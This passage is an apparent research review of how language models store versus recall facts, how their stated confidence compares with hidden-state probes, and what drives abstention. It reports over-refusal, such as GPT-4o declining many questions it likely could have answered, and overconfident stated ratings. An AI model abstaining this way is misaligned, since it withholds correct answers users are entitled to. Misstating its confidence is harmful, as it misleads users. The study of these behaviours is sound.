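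The researchers ran 13 models with and without "thinking", or writing out intermediate text before the answer. The GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models are specifically trained to do this. For GPT-4.1 and the open Gemma 3 models, they used a prompt to think step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses and was also one of the models tested, but a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

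Each fact falls into one of five profiles for each model. The last four columns give the percentage of facts in each profile.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | yes | no, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
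| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answer without thinking, they fail to recall 25% to 33% of them, according to the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, the figures are 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5 (the sums of the second and fourth rows). Thinking reduces the failures to 11% or 12%.

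Model size affects encoding much more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%. Recall failures rise because the small model encodes few facts that it could then fail to recall. For the strongest models, most of the remaining errors are recall failures. Even for GPT-5.2, which encodes a little less than GPT-5, they make up over 70%. The conclusions do not depend on the 0.5 cutoff, and encoding stays nearly complete in the strongest models even with a cutoff of 0.99.

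WikiProfile covers facts from an encyclopedia that models have almost certainly read, so the near-complete encoding is little evidence of how well models encode facts from obscure documents or private records.

### Whether the passage retrieves the answer or gives it away

All of these figures depend on the encoding test. If a model can infer the missing word from the passage, the test counts the fact as stored even when the model never learned it, and so misclassifies an encoding failure as a recall failure.

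As precautions, Calderon and colleagues did not allow thinking in the encoding tests and screened out easy completions. Their instructions to the model that selected the facts give the example of an airline based in "Johannesburg, ...", which a model can complete with "South Africa" without knowing anything about the airline. Gemma 3 1B reproduced only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, so the passages evidently don't give the answers away to a weak model. A stronger model can infer more from the same clues, however. The most direct check would use passages about events after a model's training ended, which the model could complete only by inference, but Calderon and colleagues do not report such a check.

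*Thinking to Recall* shows that context can help a model recall a fact without containing the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before answering factual questions. They deleted any statement that tied the correct answer, or the model's final answer, to the question. Then they gave the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning switched off. It recovered more correct answers than it did with meaningless filler of similar length. For example, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when it first saw a list of the other kings.

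Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to the way one idea brings related ones to mind. A Wikipedia passage probably works similarly, in which case the encoding test finds stored facts. But related facts can also help a model guess by narrowing the options, and neither study can fully separate the two effects. For a name such as "Bobby Paterson", retrieval is much more likely than guessing, because nothing about a Glasgow band in 1985 points to that name. For a date, a country or a profession, the passage could make guessing easier. The 95% to 98% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the models have stored, at least for the kind of facts in WikiProfile.

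### Rare facts, reversed questions and recognition

Recall failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. The recall gap was much wider than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

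Earlier researchers usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to a failure to learn them. On this evidence, large models have learned many of these facts but can't recall them when asked. Part of the difference could arise because models infer more from the passage when they remember less, but inference would have to be very successful to raise the figure from 63% to 94%.

Reversed questions are also harder. Researchers call this the "reversal curse", after the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct direction and 74.0% in reverse. The direct figure is a useful check on the strict definition of knowing because it requires only the two direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tests. GPT-5 still fails on about one encoded fact in six. Wording seems to matter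 less. None of 104 statistical comparisons between article-like and everyday phrasings showed a significant difference in success rate.

Limiting the comparison to encoded facts might favour the direct questions, because they have the same answers as the encoding tests. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all facts, and the reverse questions were still substantially harder.

The gap disappears in multiple choice. With four options, nine models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If a model had stored the link in only one direction, it should struggle with the reverse question in any format. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and that the failure is in producing the answer.

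However, multiple choice is also easier because a model can reject wrong options without knowing the right one. The researchers shuffled the options so that always picking the same letter would score 25%, but shuffling doesn't prevent elimination. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options. A model can rule that out from the wording alone. Choosing the right band is good evidence that the model associates it with Paterson, but weaker evidence that the model stores the fact as fully in reverse.

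### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly, in models trained to think. It helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two from 9 points to 2.

These questions take a single step to answer, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. In the models trained to think, it increased the number of questions on which nearly all of the eight answers were right. More varied answers can't explain that gain in consistency, though they could explain why a model that was wrong eight times out of eight is now right twice. Prompting the Gemma 3 models to think step by step made at least one correct answer more likely and consistently correct answers less likely,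 as added variety would. According to the published profiles, thinking recovered only about a fifth of the facts that Gemma 3 27B encoded but did not directly know.

The models might instead work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues argue against this because thinking recovers only 5% to 20% of facts that a model has not encoded. For the best models, however, this rate is based on very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode about 2% of the facts, or about 40. Calderon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that has not encoded a fact may lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

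The experiment with repeated "Let me think." filler suggested that extra computation also plays a part. Gekhman and colleagues found that a single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the benefit does not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On one set of questions, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning.

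Reasoning can also cause wrong answers, because the facts a model recalls along the way may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a model that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every recalled fact was true and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, another set of short factual questions, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. The correct-answer rates with and without false facts were then much closer, with regression slopes of 0.86 and 0.84, where 1 would suggest no effect. These slopes may still overstate the effect, because some rates came from as few as ten attempts, and noise in such rates also pulls a slope below 1.

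Work on other models supports the main result. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by less than one point. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers to trivia questions. This raised its accuracy to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The increase on the much harder SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant.

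The gains on new questions suggest that training improved the model's access to facts it already had. These gains are one reason some researchers would improve recall before training a model to abstain. But Ma and Hewitt did not test which facts the model had stored. When they read its reasoning, it looked no better than before training. The trained model often just stated the right answer sooner, and they say it sometimes seems to have become a better guesser.

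### Correct answers behind "unsure"

A different kind of behavioural test uses the output probabilities of open models. It asks whether the correct answer was among the likeliest continuations when the model said something else. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. They propose a measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the *k* most probable tokens:

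$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{N^{k}_{\text{correct}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, and the numerator counts those with a match. Tao and colleagues tested nine open models on questions about general knowledge (from the DBpedia database), films and books. They instructed the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and included an example question about an invented country with "unsure" as the answer.

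On the most common DBpedia entities, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8% of questions correctly. Its Hits@k was 48.3% at *k* = 5 and 90.5% at *k* = 100. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for *k* = 5, which does not match its tables.) Taken literally, these numbers mean that the model stores the answers to about 90% of the questions but answers only about 10% correctly.

The matching rule makes that reading unreliable. A token is usually only part of a word, so Tao and colleagues count a match if any of the top *k* tokens shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. If the answer is "Boston", both "Houston" and the fragment "ton" count as matches because they contain "ton". An answer that includes the word "the" matches the token "the". A long answer contains many three-letter sequences, so an accidental match becomes likely when it is compared with 100 tokens.

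The results contain signs of this. Qwen2 1.5B answered 1.2% of the common DBpedia questions correctly but had a Hits@100 of 75.3%. Llama 2 70B, a far larger model, answered 16.0% correctly but had a lower Hits@100 of 70.5%. Tao and colleagues take such differences in ranking as evidence that Hits@k measures something deeper than accuracy, and suggest that newer models remember more. A simpler explanation is that newer models tend to have larger vocabularies with longer tokens, which have more chances to share three letters with an answer. Comparing each question's top tokens with the answer to an unrelated question would show how often matches happen by accident. Without that control, Hits@k at large *k* can't be used to estimate knowledge.

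Tao and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because the model has to complete an answer. When the model was about to say "unsure", they took its most probable tokens and removed any that began with "uns", were blank, had fewer than three characters or were common function words. They appended the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on common DBpedia entities.

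| Model | Normal decoding | "Unsure" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5 | 16.7 |

When given the option to say "unsure", Llama 3 70B therefore withheld correct answers to at least 12% of the questions, about as many as it gave. On rarer entities, its accuracy also roughly doubled, from 6.0% to 12.7%.

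The table does not show how many wrong answers the same procedure produced, and Tao and colleagues do not give a count, but a rough limit can be worked out for Llama 3 8B. More than half of its DBpedia responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, and blocking them raised the share of correct answers by 3.8 percentage points. If the procedure applied to all of those responses, fewer than 8% of them became correct, so the model was right to hold back more than nine times out of ten. Tao and colleagues present the procedure as a way to measure suppressed answers and do not recommend it for deployed systems.

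### Restricting the answer to a list of names

Another way to bring out a stored answer is to let the model write only the names of plausible entities. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) first retrieve a list of candidates from a database. For a question about which teams Lionel Messi has played for, the list contains every entity that the database records as somebody's team. They put the candidates into a prefix tree, which stores names as branching paths of tokens. At each step the model can choose only a token that continues one of the paths, so it always produces a complete name from the list. A separator token lets it give several names.

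The researchers wrote 19,137 questions from YAGO, a cleaned-up database of general knowledge, and scored answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gives). The method raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 32.3% to 46.0%. It raised the 8B version's score from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above what the 70B model scored without it. On KAMEL, a set of more specialised questions, the 70B model's score rose from 8.7% to 32.0%.

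Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which accepts only an exact match with the official name, so normal decoding loses credit for correct answers in other words. El Hamdani and colleagues compare the two methods on four sample questions. In one, the model gives marble as the material of the Washington Square Arch, but the expected answer is "Tuckahoe marble". In two others, it adds extra names or explanation to an answer that is at least partly right. The constraint corrects a plainly wrong answer only in the fourth, about the language of an Indian television series, where it changes "Punjabi" to "Hindi".

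The list also makes guessing easier. On KAMEL, the score for questions about a singer's voice type rose from 0% to 45.3%, but there are only a few common voice types, and a singer's first name often rules out half of them. El Hamdani and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for each type of question, and it scored 5.1% on the YAGO questions. This rules out simply guessing the most frequent answer as an explanation, but not guessing from clues in the question, such as a name that suggests a nationality.

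They also replaced the tailored list with one list of 3.6 million entities for all questions. A model choosing from that list still has to write an official name but gets almost no help in working out what kind of thing to name. With the general list, the 70B model scored 35.8% and kept 3.5 points of its original 13.7-point gain. The other 10.2 points depended on having candidates chosen for the question. The 8B model kept 8.3 of its 12.2 points. The remaining gains still mix recovered facts with corrected wording. Measuring how many facts the constraint recovers would require grading normally decoded answers with a grader that accepts synonyms, like the one Calderon and colleagues used.

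## Calibration studies: internal confidence compared with stated confidence

A model that can't recall a fact does less harm if it gives a realistic estimate of its chance of being right. Most users see only the estimate it puts into words. Several studies from 2026 compare this stated confidence with a probe's estimate for the same answers, based on the model's hidden states.

### The same answers, scored twice

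In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They prompted each model to think about both the answer and its confidence, then give the answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 100. They collected ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, SimpleQA-Verified and NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the responses.

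The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. Xi and colleagues trained it on responses to about 10,000 other TriviaQA questions and chose the layer using only TriviaQA, so the other three sets were new to it. The results for Qwen follow.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
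|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

With Ministral, the probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on every benchmark. On TriviaQA, for example, its ECE was 0.023, compared with 0.247 for stated confidence.

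Qwen's stated confidence is badly calibrated because it hardly changes with the difficulty of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 7% on SimpleQA-Verified, but its average stated confidence fell only from about 0.9 to about 0.7. The confidence figures are inferred from its ECE, which equals average confidence minus accuracy when a model is overconfident at every level. Xi and colleagues suggest that stated confidence reflects the model's willingness to commit to an answer more than the evidence for it.

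A confidence score that barely varies can look well calibrated by luck. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Qwen stated a confidence near 0.9 for almost every answer, and its ECE was only 0.085. Fine-tuned versions of the model scored 84% on these questions, so a constant 0.9 could not have been far off. AUROC better shows the difference between stated confidence and a probe trained on MMLU, at 0.729 for stated confidence and 0.857 for the probe.

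The probe's ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions is partly due to a lucky choice of layer and settings. Many combinations did about equally well on TriviaQA, and Xi and colleagues checked how the best 40 would have performed on other datasets. The worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified. Even the worst of these probes was far better calibrated than stated confidence.

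The probe's ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA-Verified is also large relative to the model's 6.6% success rate there. If the probe's errors were all overconfidence, its average estimate was about 14%, roughly twice the true rate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), was 0.076. Lower is better, and giving every answer a confidence of 6.6% would have scored about 0.062 (0.066 × 0.934). Nobody could have known to use 6.6% in advance, but the comparison shows that the probe added little on questions the model almost always got wrong.

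Missing scores do not explain the gap. Qwen failed to give a usable number for 28% of its NQ-open responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison on questions where most responses included one. On these questions, the average ECE across the four benchmarks was 0.449 for stated confidence and 0.049 for the probe. Grading errors are harder to rule out. A hand check of 500 TriviaQA responses found mistakes, and correcting them left every ECE unchanged. But the same grader labeled both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned some of the grader's biases, as Xi and colleagues acknowledge.

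### Better calibration without better ranking

Xi and colleagues' probe was ahead on both ECE and AUROC, but the two advantages do not always go together. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. A typical question asks where a court hearing or a football match will take place, and most prompts include news articles, so this is not closed-book question answering. The prompt also told the model that it would lose points for misplaced confidence. (Silico, an AI research platform from the interpretability company Goodfire, ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed them.)

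On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability were about equally good at picking out the correct forecasts (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's estimates were closer to the actual success rates (ECE 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability).

The stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 only 44% of the time. Someone who knew this could correct 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 without access to hidden states, and the forecasts would stay in the same order. Sarfati and colleagues did not report a corrected version for these forecasts, but their results give no reason to think the probe's lower ECE came from extra information about which forecasts were right.

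The calibration of confidence estimates from hidden states also depended on the type of probe. Sarfati and colleagues tried several ways of combining activations from the prompt and the reasoning. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily discriminated well but were consistently overconfident. The probe they chose, which used how activations vary together across the text, discriminated about as well and was much better calibrated.

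There is also direct evidence that the two readouts overlap. The researchers removed a news article from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and measured how both readouts changed. In 84% of 1,792 such cases, a probe correctly predicted whether the stated probability rose or fell.

The probe had a larger advantage on two general-purpose models that the researchers used without further training. On GLM-4.5-Air, its ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.255 for stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691. The AUROC advantage remained after the researchers excluded responses that gave a probability partway through the reasoning. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ECE was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was also higher, but this model often drafted its answer in the text that the probe read. On the 423 usable responses without such a draft, the AUROC advantage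 was 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero.

### Recalibrating stated confidence on the same labels

Comparing a probe with raw stated confidence is unfair in one important way. The probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the model states its number without any such feedback. Logistic regression in particular gets its average right by construction. Training minimises the log loss

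$$L = -\sum_i \bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Xi and colleagues added a penalty on the weights but not on the constant *b*. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *b* must be zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0$$

The average of the probe's estimates on its training data equals the model's accuracy on that data, even if the hidden states contain nothing useful. A probe that learned nothing from them would give every TriviaQA answer about 0.73, the model's accuracy there, and be almost perfectly calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. So low ECE on questions like those the probe was trained on is weak evidence that a model has well-calibrated internal confidence.

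A fairer test also uses labelled answers to adjust stated confidence. Xi and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated number with the success rate observed at about that level and never maps a higher number to a lower probability. They also trained a logistic regression on the stated score, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations and the probability of the answer tokens. They fitted both methods using only TriviaQA labels. In the table, "new sets" is the average over the other three benchmarks. The probe's figures come from a second evaluation run and differ slightly from those above.

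| Score (Qwen3-14B) | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | New sets ECE | New sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, raw | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Four combined features | 0.042 | 0.858 | 0.332 | 0.697 |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration removes the probe's entire advantage in ECE, so the tenfold gap between raw stated confidence and the probe came from the difference in fitting. The gap in AUROC remains because isotonic regression does not reorder the answers, although it creates some ties. The hidden state therefore carries information about correctness that the stated number lacks. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, was 0.128 for recalibrated stated confidence and 0.080 for the probe.

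The probe uses a hidden state that comes after the whole chain of reasoning, so it could do well by picking up doubts the model has written down, which a reader could see too. The four-feature classifier is a control for this, and it closes only a little of the AUROC gap. This suggests that length and hesitation do not account for most of the probe's advantage, though a classifier trained on the full text might do better.

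The probe's AUROC is calculated over all questions pooled together, so much of it reflects how well the probe separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Deciding whether to answer requires this information.

### How the scores fare on new domains

On the new question sets, recalibration halved the ECE of stated confidence but left it more than four times the probe's. If answers stated at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA, for example, the recalibrated score will also be 80% for answers stated at 95% on SimpleQA-Verified, where hardly any of them are right. The model keeps stating high confidence on the harder questions, so the correction doesn't adjust for their difficulty. The hidden states, however, evidently change enough to lower the probe's estimates.

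This comparison is fair because neither score used labels from the new sets. A developer with such labels could recalibrate again and probably remove most of the difference in ECE, but the difference in ranking would remain. The probe scored 0.898 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.817 against 0.705 on NQ-open. On SimpleQA-Verified it led by only 0.670 to 0.627, with margins of error of about 0.05 and 0.04, so that difference may be due to chance.

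Poor calibration does little harm to abstention in a single domain if the developer has labelled examples for choosing the threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same effect as rescaling the score so that 0.9 becomes 0.5. Calibration matters more when one threshold has to work for different kinds of questions, as in a general assistant. Xi and colleagues' results suggest that the probe is the better choice there, provided all the questions are short and factual.

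A probe's probabilities are less reliable on questions further from its training data. When Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its estimates no longer matched the success rates. Sarfati and colleagues found a similar decline with forecasts. On sports questions, their probe had an ECE of 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178. The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence, but its error was about three times as large as on the original test.

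In one experiment, recalibrated stated confidence was better calibrated than a probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a form of reinforcement learning that optimises the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. They then trained a probe on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC. Stated confidence recalibrated with isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe still discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, a score from token probabilities. On Qwen3-8B without this training, the probe was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for recalibrated token probabilities.

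So the probe may not keep its advantage on new domains once developers have trained a model to state its confidence well. The training target can be correct answers or the probe's own scores, which Xi and colleagues went on to use.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Some studies use "internal confidence" to mean token probabilities, so they address a different question. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. The correlation across individual answers averaged only 0.135.

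Averaging makes the relationship look stronger than it is. When the researchers took the mean of each score for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the means was 0.48. But much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, score higher than base models on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the means was about zero. The stated confidence of these models was also worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models.

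Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model gives 9 or 10 to nearly every answer, its ratings cannot reflect differences in token probability between answers. The token probabilities of instruction-tuned models also bunch up near 1, which further lowers the correlation. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link with token probabilities. Asking the model to base its rating on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

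Stated confidence can be useful even when it is only weakly linked to token probabilities, because token probabilities do not measure truth. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

In Xi and colleagues' tests, token probabilities were a worse guide to correctness than stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the average probability of Qwen's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.825 for its stated confidence. On SimpleQA-Verified, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.897, which implies that they averaged about 0.96 for answers that were nearly all wrong. They are likely this high because the model has usually chosen its answer by the end of its reasoning and only has to copy it. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency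 into Verbal Confidence* reports that in smaller chat models, the spread of the token probabilities distinguishes correct from incorrect answers much better than stated confidence does. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on either measure and poorly calibrated on the other.

In translation, neither internal nor stated confidence is clearly better. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared token probabilities with the confidence that models stated for each word or token. It used English texts that two open models had translated into five languages, with errors marked by human annotators. The two methods found errors about equally well, though neither was very successful. The best-calibrated score was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability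 over possible next tokens. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for one model and 0.05 for the other, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 when the models rated each word on a six-step verbal scale.

Yet the two kinds of score correlated weakly or not at all. When several synonyms fit, each gets a lower token probability, but a rating of the finished word need not change. The models were also not told that they were rating their own translations, so their ratings may have been closer to judgements of someone else's work than to self-knowledge.

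### Separate directions in the activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both signals inside a model, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained one linear probe to predict the model's actual accuracy and another to predict the confidence it would state. On test data, the probes explained 55% and 85% of the variance. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

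The finding offers a mechanistic explanation of overconfidence. The model encodes how likely it is to be right, but the number it states depends mainly on something else. This would also explain why recalibration can't recover the model's internal estimate, since it adjusts the stated number using only that number.

A right angle between two probes is weaker evidence than it may appear, however. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random have a typical cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so nearly all unrelated pairs are close to perpendicular. Nor does a right angle mean that the two readings are uncorrelated. For probes with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, the correlation between their readings is

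$$\rho = \frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. This equals the cosine only if all the activations are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second are exactly perpendicular, yet their readings have a correlation of 1. Perpendicular directions are therefore compatible with Xi and colleagues' result that Qwen's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.825 on TriviaQA, contains a good deal of information about correctness.

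The angle between the two signals also depended on how researchers asked for the confidence, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions by contrasting groups of examples. The cosine between these directions was +0.26 when they asked the model only for its confidence and −0.63 when they asked it to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. In the second case, the direction for higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy.

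## Behavioural and intervention studies: what makes a model abstain

A successful probe does not show that a model uses its internal confidence to decide whether to abstain. Researchers can test whether it does by measuring the model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, then checking whether that confidence predicts what the model does once it has the option. They can also intervene on the model's hidden states. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did both in a four-phase experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

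### Confidence before the option to abstain

The researchers turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test by having a language model write three wrong answers to each question. In phase 1, the model under test had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to its choice and calibrated this probability by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

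Phase 2 repeated the 1,000 questions with a fifth option, for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options (in fact, every question had one) and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." The researchers then modelled the probability of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

where *C* is the token-level confidence from phase 1 and *D* is the share of 20 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o got the question right with the options shuffled.

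Confidence was by far the best predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained. Its standardised effect was 0.99, about ten times that of question difficulty, how well Wikipedia text matched the question, or any feature of the question's wording and topic. Raising confidence by 10 points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence alone still left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (1 would be a perfect fit). Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

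From the fitted curve, Kumaran and colleagues also estimate the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain as 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is doubtful, because the coefficients of their confidence-only model imply 56% (2.746/4.871). Either way, the models differ widely in how much confidence they need before they answer.

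A model can base its abstention on confidence and still abstain badly. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct when it must answer | Correct when it may abstain | Wrong when it may abstain | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 82.0 |

By abstaining, DeepSeek avoided 28 wrong answers and gave up 54 right ones for every 100 questions, while GPT-4o avoided 23 and gave up 34. If GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered was about the same as its phase 1 accuracy on those questions, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered. Some of this over-refusal happened because the prompt urged caution. Still, the decision to abstain followed confidence much more closely than correctness.

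In phase 4, the researchers told the models what threshold to use, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence affected the decision about as strongly as the threshold did. However, it did not apply the rule literally, since at 80% confidence it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Given the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

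### Steering the decision

These results are correlations, so something else could drive both confidence and abstention. Phase 3 tested whether confidence affects abstention by using activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it processes a prompt. This phase used Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to the model's activations.

To build the vector, they took phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each, the calibrated probability of its best answer minus that of the abstention option:

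$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

They averaged the hidden states of 25 questions with high margins and subtracted the average for 25 with low margins. Adding this vector should make the model more confident, and subtracting the vector should make the model less confident. They scaled the vector to 3% of the typical size of the hidden states, multiplied it by up to 2, and tested it on 500 other questions.

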